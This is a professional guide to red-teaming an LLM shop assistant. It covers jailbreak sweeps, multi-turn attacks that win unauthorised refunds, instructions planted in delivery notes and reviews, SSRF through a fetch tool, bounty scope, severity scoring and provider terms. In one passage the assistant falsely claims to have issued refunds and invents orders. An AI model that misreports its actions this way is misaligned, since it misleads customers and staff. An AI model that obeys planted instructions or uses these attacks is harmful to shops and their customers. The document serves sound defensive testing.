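The scanner has to communicate with the chat in the same way as the shop's web page. Streaming often makes this difficult, because the server sends an answer in pieces while the model is still writing it. In *Getting Started Using LLMs in Application Testing With an MVP*, Walton (2025) found that streaming didn't suit his tool, which expects one reply to each request. If a scanner keeps only the first piece, the evaluator may receive only an apology and not the poem that follows.

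The testers compare ten of the scanner's recorded responses with what they see in the browser. They also check that new conversations keep nothing from earlier ones. One tester gives the assistant an invented word, starts another conversation and asks for the word. If the assistant gives the word, the application has a memory that could carry the effects of one attack into the next.

They then check that the assistant works. A test customer reports a cracked table leg and asks for 40 euros, which the assistant should refund. If the refund function is broken in the staging copy, every refund attack will fail, and the assistant will look secure even if it isn't.

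Next, the scanner runs a baseline by sending each of the ten requests five times without any jailbreak technique, for 50 runs in total. Suppose that the assistant refuses 48 times but, in two runs of the same request, refunds an order after the deadline because it has miscounted the days. The testers report this as a fault that an honest customer could trigger by accident. They credit a jailbreak technique with later successes on that request only if the success rate is clearly higher than two in five.

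### The automated sweep

The testers pick 20 techniques. With ten intents and five repeats, this makes 1,000 attempts in addition to the 50 baseline runs. Sixteen of the techniques send a single message, while four carry on a conversation of up to eight messages. The number of messages to the assistant, including the baseline, is therefore at most

$$50 + 16\times10\times5 + 4\times10\times5\times8 = 2{,}450$$

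At six messages a minute, the baseline and the sweep together take almost seven hours, so the testers can run most of it overnight.

The limit of eight messages is a compromise. NVISO cites research in which Tree of Attacks with Pruning took 16.2 tries on average to break GPT-4o. The testers might therefore find more faults with a higher limit, but they would need a larger message allowance from the shop.

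The scanner runs the attempts in random order. If it worked through one technique at a time and the connection got worse at midnight, the later techniques would look weaker than they are. For the same reason, the shop agrees not to release a new version during the night. A tester watches the first half-hour, when most configuration errors show up, and stays on call for the rest.

### Confirming results by hand

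The next morning, the testers compare the evaluator's labels with the evidence. Suppose the evaluator labelled 17 of the 100 attempts to get a refund of more than 100 euros as successful, but the refund log shows only nine such refunds. Eight of them came from attempts labelled successful. In the other nine attempts with that label, the assistant claimed to have issued a refund but had not. The evaluator labelled the attempt behind the remaining refund a failure because the assistant issued the money without mentioning it.

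The evaluator has also flagged six responses that appear to show another customer's order. None of them contains the invented product name, and the order function refused every request for another account's data, so the assistant made these orders up. It hasn't leaked anyone's data, but the shop may still want to know that its assistant invents orders.

Four of the nine large refunds came from one gradual multi-turn technique, which worked in four of its five attempts. This rate may be partly luck, since it is the highest among 20 techniques. The testers repeat the attack in 20 new conversations and succeed in 14 of them. They report 14 out of 20, because the new results played no part in choosing the technique.

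The testers then work by hand, using what they have learned. One tester claims 90 euros for a scratched table, then claims it again for the same scratch in a second conversation, and the assistant pays both times. None of the ten intents covered this, because the shop had no written rule limiting customers to one claim for the same damage. Another tester gets the assistant to include web code in a summary for a colleague, and the staff page runs the code. A judge model that reads only the chat would have missed this, because the code ran outside the chat.

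NVISO's article on penetration testing describes a similar gap. A team tested a chatbot with known jailbreaks to check that it wouldn't reveal its system prompt. Two days after launch, a user extracted the prompt with a variation of role confusion that the team's automated tests didn't include. The story is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because NVISO doesn't name the company.

### Automated and manual methods in practice

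In February 2026, NVISO published its promptfoo test of the deliberately vulnerable three-tool chatbot. Promptfoo initially reported that the chatbot had passed 93.33% of the tests, but the tester found a successful attack that the grader had missed, which reduced the pass rate to 86.66%. The grader had apparently detected only one of the two successful attacks. NVISO describes the later gain from an iterative strategy as 10%, but it was about 13 percentage points.

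Testers also need evidence from outside the chat. The file of contract rates that the chatbot gave to the test user contained no rates, only general rules about bookings and complaints. This doesn't matter with NVISO's mock data, but on a client's system, the same response could mean that the model had made up the document. The grader accepted the chatbot's claim to have retrieved the file, but a tester would have to check the tool's log before reporting a leak.

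NVISO knew about the missing authorisation check and chose plugins for that type of fault. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that promptfoo can exploit this kind of weakness, but it gives little indication of how many unknown faults it would find.

The security firm TrustedSec describes a "primarily manual approach" in its *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment*. Testers first investigate everything the model relies on, including its prompts and reference material. They then examine how the application communicates with other systems and look for faults in the business logic. Jailbreaks are one of seven types of attack on TrustedSec's list, which also includes unauthorised actions, hidden instructions, and ordinary web attacks on the connected interfaces.

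TrustedSec also recommends ways to fix the underlying cause of each problem. For the furniture shop, this would mean having the refund function check the amount. If the shop only blocked the wording of the successful prompt, a customer could rephrase it.

The firm doesn't reject automation. Walton, who works there, wrote a small extension for Burp Suite, a program that web testers use to intercept and repeat requests. The extension lets a language model write the attacks, and the model can run on the tester's own computer. He argues that a tester should be able to start attacking on the first day instead of spending six hours on scripting and starting on the second. In his demonstration against a public prompt game, the model failed in all seven attempts, though Walton found its prompts reasonable. He kept the number of requests low because the website wasn't his.

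Neither firm compares the two methods on the same application, and TrustedSec's page is a sales description without results, but the furniture shop's test suggests how to divide the work. Automation is better for repetitive work because few people would make the last hundred of 1,050 attempts as carefully as the first. It also produces the baseline and a complete record. People are better at noticing that a summary for staff is a separate way into the system, or that nobody thought of a second claim for the same scratch.

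In a week-long test, the testers might spend a day on mapping, half a day on connecting the scanner, a night on the sweep and two days on manual work. That leaves time to confirm the findings in production and write the report. If only two days are available, it is probably better to shorten the sweep than the mapping, because the testers found the missing check on refunds during mapping.

### Precautions in production

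Even 20 conversations with the live assistant can do damage, so the testers and the shop take precautions before the first one.

Refunds are the most obvious hazard because they involve real money. The shop places a few orders from the test accounts and pays with its own card. The testers request the smallest refund that would demonstrate the flaw, such as 101 euros, and the accounts department reverses each payment the same day. If the shop can't reverse a type of transaction, the testers should test it only in the staging copy.

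Other customers' data needs more care, since nobody can undo a disclosure. The testers use two accounts and try to read one account's data from the other. They never guess real order numbers. If a real customer's details appear anyway, they stop, tell the shop and keep only what they need to identify the fault. They also have to check where else the details have gone, because the scanner may have sent the response to an evaluator run by another company.

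An assistant with a memory may store what a tester tells it and use it in later conversations. Promptfoo offers tests for poisoned memory and for leaks between sessions, but testers should run these in the staging copy if customers share any of the memory. In production, the shop should be able to delete the test accounts' memory afterwards.

Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Security* recommends logging a chatbot's inputs and outputs for audits, so the adversarial prompts will probably also end up in the shop's records. They could distort its statistics or get into the examples it uses to improve the assistant. The shop can filter out the test prompts if the test accounts are labelled.

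The shop might overlook the test's effect on its own staff. Whenever the assistant correctly passes on a request for a large refund, a staff member receives a summary and may start to deal with it. Twenty strange requests in one afternoon could waste a lot of staff time, so the shop can send summaries from the test accounts to a separate queue.

Token cost is a smaller worry at this scale. Most model providers charge by the token, which is a fragment of a word. If each message uses 4,000 tokens, the 2,450 messages of the baseline and sweep use about ten million, which would cost roughly 30 euros at an assumed price of three euros per million. A faulty loop could multiply that cost overnight. The safest precaution is a limit in the scanner itself. A spending cap on the shop's account with the provider would also work, but once the scanner reached it, the assistant might stop answering real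 customers.

Rate limits can affect customers in the same way if the live assistant has a fixed allowance of requests per minute. The testers therefore work slowly, outside the shop's busy hours, and pause if the server reports too many requests. The shop may agree to lift the limit in the staging copy to save time. The report should mention this, because a real attacker would face the limit.

The shop has to decide whether to warn its security team about the test. It can give the team the test accounts and the testers' network addresses in advance, so that nobody wastes time investigating. Or it can tell only one person, to find out whether the team notices the attack and how fast it responds. The speed matters because, as OWASP points out, an alert can make a successful attack acceptable if the response is fast enough. Someone must still be able to tell the team that the attack is a test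 before it calls the police or shuts down the website.

Finally, the testers need unambiguous stop conditions. For this test, they might stop if they see a real customer's data, if the assistant changes an order outside the test accounts, if the website slows down noticeably, or if they can't reach the shop's contact. Both sides should practise stopping before the test begins. The testers halt the scanner and check that no messages are still queued, and the shop disables the test accounts.

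### Demonstrating the impact

With these precautions in place, the testers repeat the multi-turn attack on the live assistant. The first conversation fails. In the second, the assistant refunds 101 euros to the test card, and the shop's accounts department confirms the payment. The testers then stop. They already know from the staging copy that the refund function accepts 5,000 euros, so they would learn little from a larger refund on the live system.

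If both conversations had failed, the testers would have tried several more, because an attack that works 70% of the time fails twice in a row 9% of the time. After ten failures, they would have suspected a difference between the installations, such as a fraud check that the staging copy lacks.

### What makes a finding reproducible

A screenshot of an embarrassing answer is not enough for a developer who has to fix the fault, or for another tester who has to check the fix. OWASP asks for the steps to reproduce a finding and the rate at which it occurred. For the shop's assistant, a complete finding contains:

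- what the attacker can achieve, in one or two sentences
- the installation, date and time, with the versions of the application, system prompt, model and guardrail
- the account and its role, and the state of the order at the start
- every message in its original form and order, including any text that the testers hid in a delivery note
- the full responses, the tool calls and the matching entries in the refund log
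- the result of the same request without a jailbreak technique
- the number of attempts and successes, and the definition of success
- the scanner's version and settings, and the attacker model if there was one
- the cause, and how the testers confirmed it
- a recommended fix and a way to test it
- anything that the testers changed and whether the shop has restored it

The summary at the top can be short:

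> A logged-in customer can persuade the assistant to refund more than 100 euros. On the staging copy, a gradual multi-turn technique succeeded in 14 of 20 new conversations, while five plain requests for the same refund all failed. On the live assistant, the second of two attempts resulted in a 101-euro refund to a test card, which the shop has reversed. The refund function does not check the amount. Appendix B contains the complete conversations, log entries and versions.

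In the report, the testers also rate the finding's severity by what an attacker could gain and how easily. The report should list what they didn't examine, such as instructions hidden in help pages, because OWASP treats gaps in coverage as findings. Since the appendix contains a working attack, the testers send it through an encrypted channel and only to the people who need it.

### The retest

The shop adds a check to the refund function and changes the system prompt. The testers first call the function directly with 101 euros, and it rejects the refund. This is stronger evidence than any number of failed prompts, because ordinary code returns the same result every time. If the shop had changed only the system prompt, 20 failures in 20 new conversations would be compatible with a success rate of up to 14%.

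They then replay the successful conversations through the chat. They also have the attacker model write new ones, because the old messages may not fit the assistant's new answers. Some fixes need separate tests, because the new check on the amount doesn't prevent two refunds of 90 euros for the same scratch.

The testers also check that the shop hasn't broken anything. The customer with the cracked table leg should still get 40 euros, and a refund of exactly 100 euros should go through.

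If the shop pays for a second full sweep, the testers compare the results by intent as well as in total. Gupta gives the example of a fix that improves the average score but leaves a few high-risk failures. The shop would gain little if the assistant wrote fewer poems but still sent refunds to a stranger's card.

According to NeuralTrust, OWASP's manual recommends adding successful attacks to the client's automated build tests and writing a rule to detect each one in the live application. The shop could set an alert for any refund above 100 euros that no colleague has approved. This alert doesn't depend on the attack's wording, so it would also work against techniques nobody thought of during the test.

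## When is a successful jailbreak a security vulnerability?

A jailbreak gets past a restriction, but security teams disagree about whether that alone makes it a vulnerability. Their answer affects who investigates a reported jailbreak, how quickly, and whether the person who found it gets paid.

Suppose the furniture shop replaces its refund function and hires the testers again. They report that a role-play prompt made the assistant write an offensive reply to a tester, and that a tester logged in to one test account got the assistant to refund an order belonging to the other account. Almost everyone would call the wrongful refund a vulnerability, but the offensive reply is harder to classify.

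### The disagreement

Many security teams treat forbidden text as a content-safety problem unless the attack crosses a security boundary, a limit on what a person may see or change in a system. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic sort security reports roughly this way. The tester who received the offensive reply had asked for it, nobody else saw it, and the shop lost no money or data.

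The best argument for this position is practical. A vulnerability report is useful when it leads to a specific repair, but a jailbreak often doesn't have one, because a developer can block one wording and leave many others that work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and that making a model fully resistant is probably impossible. If every forbidden sentence counted as a vulnerability, a scanner could also produce hundreds of reports overnight, making the one about the wrongful refund hard to find.

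The opposing position is that any reliable failure of a promised restriction is a reportable flaw. OWASP comes closest to this position, since its definition of prompt injection covers any prompt that changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. The best argument for it is that text can harm people outside the conversation. Accurate instructions for a biological weapon could do far more harm than a wrongful refund, even if the user who obtains them hasn't touched anyone else's account. Other people may also rely on the promise. A school that buys a chatbot because it won't discuss methods of self-harm has good reason to complain if the restriction regularly fails.

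Whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability depends largely on how reliably it works. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) points out that attacks on AI often exploit systems that behave probabilistically, which makes flaws harder to classify, report and fix. A developer can do little with a strange answer that appeared once, but if a technique works in 14 of 20 conversations, the developer can at least measure whether a change has reduced the rate.

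### What the bounty programmes accept

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders who report faults in its products. Google opened one for AI in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues. Google wants users to report these through the product, with details of the model and the context. The programme pays up to $20,000 for reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in one of Google's most important products, and also covers leaks of sensitive data.

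TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* nevertheless lists prompt injections among the vulnerabilities that Google accepts. Both reports could be right if Google excludes injections that only affect the text of a response but pays for those that change an account or leak data.

Microsoft publishes a guide to how it classifies reports, though the guide isn't a list of rewards. It rates a prompt injection as critical if the attacker can steal another user's data, or use that user's privileges, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops one level to important. For harmful content, Microsoft decides whether the report is in scope but doesn't give it a severity rating. It considers how detailed the response is and whether the information is available elsewhere. Its list of concerns includes hate speech and inappropriate language, so it might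 investigate an offensive reply from one of its own assistants.

OpenAI divides reports between two public programmes. Faults that give users access beyond their permissions belong in its Security Bug Bounty. The Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, covers attacks in which somebody else's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI gives rude language as an example of a result it won't pay for. But it also runs private programmes for particular harms. According to OpenAI, one pays up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats a set of biological safety tests.

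Anthropic's security bounty also excludes jailbreaks, under a policy dated May 2026 that gives a separate email address for them. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes another programme, which researchers can apply to join. It pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests rather than only for a particular question or context. Participants sign a confidentiality agreement and try to get detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. In mid-2026, Anthropic announced a further programme for jailbreaks that get round the cybersecurity safeguards of its Fable 5 model.

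OpenAI and Anthropic accept the case for reporting failed restrictions when the text itself could do great harm, but not for every restriction. A company that calls jailbreaks "out of scope" may therefore still consider some of them harmful.

Anthropic requires a working demonstration of each vulnerability and may close false or theoretical reports from automated scanners. Microsoft doesn't consider extraction of a system prompt a vulnerability, although OWASP's list includes exposure of hidden context. Microsoft's and OWASP's positions are easier to reconcile if the prompt contains a password. The serious mistake is then putting the password there, since the developer should have assumed that users could read the prompt.

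All these rules apply to the companies' own products. The furniture shop's testers report to the shop, which can decide that an offensive reply matters to its customers even if its model provider wouldn't pay for it.

### The authorisation failure behind the refund

Suppose the new refund function receives an order number and an amount from the model and pays the money without checking whose order it is. The jailbreak gets the model to call the function, but the refund goes through because the server lacks that check. Security testers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), and promptfoo's `bola` plugin tests for the same kind of fault. A customer who mistypes an order number could trigger it without a jailbreak.

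Better refusals would make the attack rarer, but an attacker could keep trying, and an instruction hidden in a delivery note might reach the same function. The shop has to repair the function itself:

```
function refund(order_number, amount, session):
    order = find order_number among session.customer's orders
    if there is no such order: reject the request
    if amount is above 100 euros: reject and tell a colleague
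    pay amount to the card used for the order
```

The `session` has to come from the server's record of who is logged in. If the model supplied the customer's identity, an attacker could try to prompt it to supply another customer's. With the check in place, a jailbroken model can still request a refund on another customer's order, but the server rejects the request.

The shop has no comparable fix for the offensive reply. It can add a guardrail that checks the assistant's language, but the guardrail will miss some insults and block some harmless replies.

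*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a published case very similar to the wrongful refund. A customer-service chatbot looked up orders by number without checking who was asking. The order numbers were predictable and nothing limited the number of requests, so the person who found the fault could obtain other customers' email addresses and shipping details.

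### Classic web vulnerabilities behind a language model

The same paper, from August 2026, covers eight familiar types of web vulnerability, including SQL injection and IDOR. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found documented cases involving language models for five of them and constructed scenarios for the other three. They argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a database, web page or internal service that trusts the model's output too much, rather than creating the vulnerability itself.

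The experiment used a concert-ticket assistant with one tool, which fetched any web address the model gave it. The same server also ran an administrative service that outsiders couldn't reach directly. An attacker therefore had to persuade the assistant to contact that service, which is a form of server-side request forgery (SSRF).

In April 2026, the researchers ran four direct attacks through the chat, ten times each, against each of seven models. The attacks were designed to probe for internal services, read user records, change data, and trigger an action that returned no visible result. Out of 40 attempts per model, 40 succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B, 37 against DeepSeek R1, 36 against Qwen3 Coder, 17 against Gemini 3 Pro Preview and 13 against GPT-oss 120B. None succeeded against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. The application was the same every time, so the differences come from the models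 or from chance.

The model's resistance also varied with the attack. GPT-oss never revealed the user records but changed data in all ten attempts, so a tester who tried only to read data would have greatly overestimated its resistance.

The researchers then added a list of permitted addresses to the system prompt and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every direct attack. They also tested an indirect attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in a concert review and an innocent user later asks about the concert. With the stricter prompt, this attack worked against Llama in all ten attempts, up from six. Its success rate against GPT-oss fell from five in ten to zero. The other five models resisted it under both prompts.

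The researchers made the prompt stricter but also rewrote the planted review to get round the new rule, so the rise for Llama doesn't show that the stricter prompt made matters worse. It does show that listing permitted addresses in a prompt doesn't enforce the list. Code that checked each address before fetching it would not have relied on the model following the prompt. The researchers recommend such code, along with network rules that block internal addresses, but they didn't test either.

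The perfect scores for GPT-5.2 and Claude also call for some caution. Even if the ten attempts on each model had been independent, ten failures would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. They weren't independent, because each set of ten took place in a single conversation. Claude's refusals became shorter as the conversation went on, which suggests that the earlier attempts influenced the later ones.

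### Rating severity

Testers usually start with what an attacker could realistically achieve. A refund on someone else's order ranks above an offensive reply because it moves money and alters another customer's account. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounty programmes, rates flaws that let attackers misuse a model's excessive permissions as P2, the second-highest of its five levels.

The access an attacker needs also matters. An attack that works for any visitor is more serious than one that requires a customer account, and a customer account is much easier to get than permission to edit the shop's help pages.

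Reliability is harder to rate because its importance depends on the attack. A low success rate gives little protection against a customer who can keep trying. A hidden instruction may get only one chance with each victim, but it can reach many of them. If 10,000 customers ask about a product whose review contains an instruction that works 2% of the time, the attack will succeed against about 200 of them. OpenAI's 50% threshold helps the company reproduce reports, but it isn't a good measure of risk because it would exclude this attack.

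A report should therefore give the success rate separately from the number of people exposed. The shop can then see whether a low rate reflects real protection or will be offset by a large number of customers.

### How well CVSS fits

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual standard for rating software vulnerabilities on a scale from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score depends on how an attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires and whether another user must take some action. It also depends on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

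CVSS suits the wrongful refund fairly well. The attacker needs an internet connection and an ordinary customer account, and the attack damages the integrity of the shop's records. If the tester rates the complexity as low and the damage as high, the score is 6.5, which is medium. However, CVSS has no field for a success rate. A tester who thinks the model's randomness makes the attack complex would lower the score to 5.3. If the tester also rates the damage as low, because each refund is small, the score drops to 3.1.

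The offensive reply gets 0 if the tester finds no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Another tester might treat the unwanted text as minor damage to integrity and score the reply 4.3, more than the lowest score for the wrongful refund. Instructions for a weapon would be similarly hard to score, because most of the harm would occur outside the system that CVSS describes. Version 4.0 lets an organisation account for danger to human safety, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of harmful request a jailbreak works on.

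CVSS is therefore reasonable for faults in the application, if the tester explains their scoring choices in the report and gives the success rate next to the score. For a jailbreak that produces only text, the score depends more on those choices than on the danger.

### Anthropic's jailbreak framework

Anthropic proposed a separate scale after a dispute over its Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic, researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release, the US government applied export controls to it and to the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both, then found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

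Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, but there was no agreed scale for judging its severity. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that by early July Anthropic had published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), along with further details of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

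The level depends on the sum of four scores:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks that the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

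If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 whatever the other scores would be. Otherwise, the sum of the scores sets a minimum level. Reviewers can raise it, for example if no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0, because every scanner can detect Log4Shell.

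This comparison with existing tools prevents a trivial jailbreak from causing an emergency, but it can also understate risk. If several companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers can already do, so each could score low even though the combined risk is high. Anthropic also has an interest in the definition, because a bypass that only reproduces what other models can do would score low, and Anthropic says Amazon's bypass was of this kind. It is developing the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which may reduce this conflict of interest.

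CJS measures how much a jailbreak helps with cyberattacks in general, so it isn't a replacement for CVSS in an application test. The wrongful refund would probably get CJS-0, the same score as the offensive reply. The shop needs a scale that includes money, customer data and the number of people affected.

### Who has to fix what

The model provider can retrain the model or change the classifiers that block dangerous requests. In response to Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The shop couldn't have made this change itself, and a provider can't repair the shop's refund function because it doesn't control the code and has no record of which customer placed which order.

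Some findings need work from both:

| Finding | Model provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Refund on another customer's order | No direct fix | Check ownership in the refund function |
| Code in a summary runs on the staff page | No direct fix | Display the summary as plain text |
| Obedience to a hidden instruction in a delivery note | Train the model to resist such instructions | Filter the note and limit what the assistant can do after reading it |
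| Offensive reply | Improve the model's training | Add a guardrail or choose another model |
| Detailed help with a weapon | Improve training and classifiers | Report it to the provider and block the topic if possible |
| Poem about autumn | None needed | Tighten the system prompt or accept the risk |

A deployer can sometimes stop an attack by switching models. In the ticket experiment, replacing Llama with GPT-5.2 would have prevented every attack the researchers observed. The tool would still have fetched any address, though, so the fault could have become exploitable again the next time the deployer changed models.

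Ready-made guardrails may not cover such faults either. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that most of the filters in Guardrails AI, a framework for checking a model's inputs and outputs, didn't directly apply to their scenarios. The exception was a filter for database commands. If a finding involves a tool, the deployer should check what the tool's code allows before working on the model's refusals.

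## Does the model or cloud provider also have to permit the test?

By signing the rules of engagement, the furniture shop allowed the testers to attack its application. But the application depends on a model and a server owned by other companies, and the shop has agreed to their terms.

Whether the model or cloud provider must also permit the test depends mainly on what the testers try to obtain. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid unapproved attempts to get round their own safeguards, so testers who ask their models for help with a weapon need permission. Testers who try to get a 110-euro refund probably don't, because only the shop has forbidden it. Microsoft lets customers arrange penetration tests of their applications on Azure, its cloud, without asking first, but this waiver covers the server and not the model.

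### The contracts behind one test

Suppose the assistant uses an OpenAI model through OpenAI's API, and the shop's server runs on Azure. The testers use Anthropic's Claude as the attacker model and another OpenAI model as the evaluator. Five agreements then apply:

| Agreement between | What it governs in this test |
|---|---|
| Shop and testers | Attacks on the assistant, the test accounts and the refund function |
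| Shop and OpenAI | What the shop and its users may do with the model |
| Shop and Microsoft | Attacks on the server and the traffic they cause |
| Testers and Anthropic | Use of Claude to write adversarial prompts |
| Testers and OpenAI | Use of a model to judge the responses |

The shop can waive its own rights but not OpenAI's. Under OpenAI's Services Agreement, the contract for business customers, the shop is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through its application. It also promises not to let those people bypass OpenAI's safety mitigations. If the testers bypass them through the shop's chat, the shop has broken that promise, even if the testers never signed anything with OpenAI. The shop's written authorisation would be evidence that it allowed them to do so.

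These clauses come from the May 2025 version. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, dates its replacement to 1 January 2026. The shop should check which version it has, because OpenAI's older *Business Terms* had no specific clause on safety mitigations. Under the May 2025 agreement, a change to OpenAI's policies also doesn't normally affect an order that both sides signed before OpenAI announced the change.

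The testers also shouldn't borrow the shop's API key, because the agreement forbids customers from transferring keys to third parties. If the testers need to call the model directly, the shop can ask OpenAI how to give them their own access.

If the shop used Claude through AWS or Google Cloud, it would have to follow Anthropic's *Usage Policy* as well as the host's terms. The policy applies to anyone who sends input to Claude, whether through Anthropic, a cloud provider or another company's product.

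### Whose safeguards the test attacks

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited" but probably means tests that it hasn't itself asked for or approved, though the testers could argue that the shop solicited the test. Either way, the ban on circumventing safeguards has no exception for tests that a customer has ordered.

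Anthropic forbids users to bypass its products' guardrails without its prior authorisation, and names jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. The same policy allows security testing with the permission of the system's owner, but only as an exemption from its rules on breaking into computers and networks. The ban on jailbreaking Claude is in a different part of the policy and has no such exemption, so the owner's permission alone does not appear to cover the shop's test.

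Both companies are protecting their own safeguards. The rules against refunds above 100 euros and against poems about autumn belong to the shop. An attack on either rule probably doesn't circumvent a safeguard of the model provider, even if the testers use role-play or another technique also used for harmful requests. Requests for weapon instructions clearly attack the provider's safeguards. The offensive reply falls in between, since both the shop and the provider may restrict abusive language.

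This distinction is an interpretation, and neither policy states it. OpenAI's own conduct gives it some support. The company has recommended promptfoo, including its jailbreak strategies, to its customers, so it can't object to every adversarial test of a customer's application. That would be a good argument if the shop had to appeal against a suspension, but the recommendation doesn't change the terms of the contract.

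Automated monitoring may also fail to distinguish a harmless test from misuse. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI describes using automated detection to enforce its rules. A detector might flag a prompt that tells the model to play a character without restrictions before anyone learns that the tester only wanted the character to write a poem.

### Azure's waiver and Microsoft's rules for AI

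Microsoft stopped requiring approval for penetration tests of Azure resources on 15 June 2017. The waiver doesn't extend to Microsoft's other cloud services. Outside testers need explicit written authorisation from the owner of the resources, and Microsoft doesn't give it on the owner's behalf. So the shop can authorise attacks on its own web server and refund function without contacting Microsoft, as long as the testers follow Microsoft's published rules. The rules also apply to a scanner run on Azure, even when its target is hosted elsewhere.

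Microsoft does not require approval for tests of AI systems, and its general rules for security testing list attempts to break out of an AI system's boundaries, for example by bypassing restrictions in the system prompt, among the activities it encourages. Microsoft also encourages testing whether models resist attempts to bypass their restrictions. The tests must take place within the customer's own tenant, which is its separate area of Microsoft's cloud, or on other systems that the testers are explicitly authorised to attack.

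Under these rules, a shop whose assistant runs on a model hosted by Microsoft could have its testers attack the assistant's refund limit. It is less clear whether they could also request weapon instructions, because the rules permit attempts to bypass restrictions but don't specify which outputs a tester may elicit. The purchase terms also still apply, and for AI services they include a code of conduct. A deployer that wants to test for seriously harmful content should check that code and get a written answer from Microsoft.

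Microsoft requires testers who find a vulnerability in one of its services to report it immediately, and forbids them to exploit it beyond an initial proof of concept. If a jailbreak of Microsoft's own content filter counts as such a vulnerability, an automated scan that repeats it 50 times to measure its success rate could break this rule. The problem doesn't arise with the refund function, because the fault there is in the shop's code.

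### What the texts cover

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts compared | Usage policies, effective 20 November 2026; Services Agreement, May 2025 version | Usage Policy, effective 12 November 2026 | Security testing rules, undated |
| Bypassing safeguards | Prohibited | Prohibited without Anthropic's prior authorisation | Encouraged within the customer's own tenant |
| Authorised security testing | No general exemption; OpenAI can approve exceptions | Allowed with the system owner's permission, but this doesn't cover jailbreaking Claude | Allowed; outside testers need the owner's written authorisation |
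| Automated traffic | No circumventing of rate or usage limits | No spammy behaviour; no use of several accounts to avoid detection | No automated testing that causes excessive traffic; no figure given |
| Prohibited content | Includes help with weapons, self-harm and malicious hacking | Includes help with weapons, self-harm and malware | Silent; the purchase terms apply |
| Sanctions | Loss of access, if necessary without notice | Warning, throttling, suspension or termination | Interruption of the test, suspension or termination of the account, legal action |

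The date of Anthropic's policy comes from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. Anthropic's separate commercial terms, dated 17 June 2025, also allow it to suspend a customer for breaking the policy.

Microsoft's permission doesn't apply to other hosts. A shop that uses AWS or Google Cloud has to check whether that provider's terms allow testers to attack the shop's server and whether they allow testers to jailbreak the model. AWS and Google publish their rules for AI services separately from those for testing infrastructure, so a page that permits penetration tests may not cover jailbreaking.

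Using a consumer account is a poor way to avoid the restrictions in business terms. OpenAI's terms for individuals also forbid bypassing safety mitigations, and they prohibit extracting output automatically. Running a scanner against a personal ChatGPT account would therefore break the terms even if the prompts were harmless.

### The attacker model and the evaluator

Even with the shop's permission, the testers are still bound by their own model suppliers' terms. Anthropic's policy prohibits using Claude to circumvent the guardrails or terms of other services. If the testers use Claude to write prompts that seek a forbidden refund, they can argue that the shop owns the guardrail and has agreed to the attack. That argument doesn't cover prompts that seek weapon instructions from the OpenAI model, because OpenAI hasn't agreed. The testers would then risk their Anthropic account, and the shop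 would risk its OpenAI account.

Claude may also refuse to write the prompts, or a filter may block them. Anthropic says a block doesn't by itself mean that the user has broken the policy. But a scanner that triggers hundreds of blocks overnight may look like an attack, and Promptfoo warns that the testers could lose the account.

The evaluator is less of a problem because it only labels responses and doesn't try to bypass anything. OpenAI explicitly allows customers to use its models for evaluation and benchmarking, subject to its rules on training. But if a jailbreak works, the evaluator receives the harmful response, and its supplier's monitoring may react to it.

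Providers also restrict how the verdicts can be used. OpenAI prohibits using its models' labels and scores to train a model meant to replace its own. If the shop saved the scan results and later used them to train an open model as a cheaper replacement for its assistant, it would probably break this rule, even though it collected the labels for a security test. An exception in the Services Agreement appears to let the shop train a classifier to recognise attacks, as long as it doesn't distribute or sell the classifier. Anthropic's policy has no such exception, and the shop would need Anthropic's authorisation to train an AI model on Claude's output.

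### What a suspension would do to the shop

If OpenAI suspends the shop's account, the live assistant stops working, and customers may see an error on the support page. This can happen even if the testers attacked only the staging copy, because both copies may use the same account.

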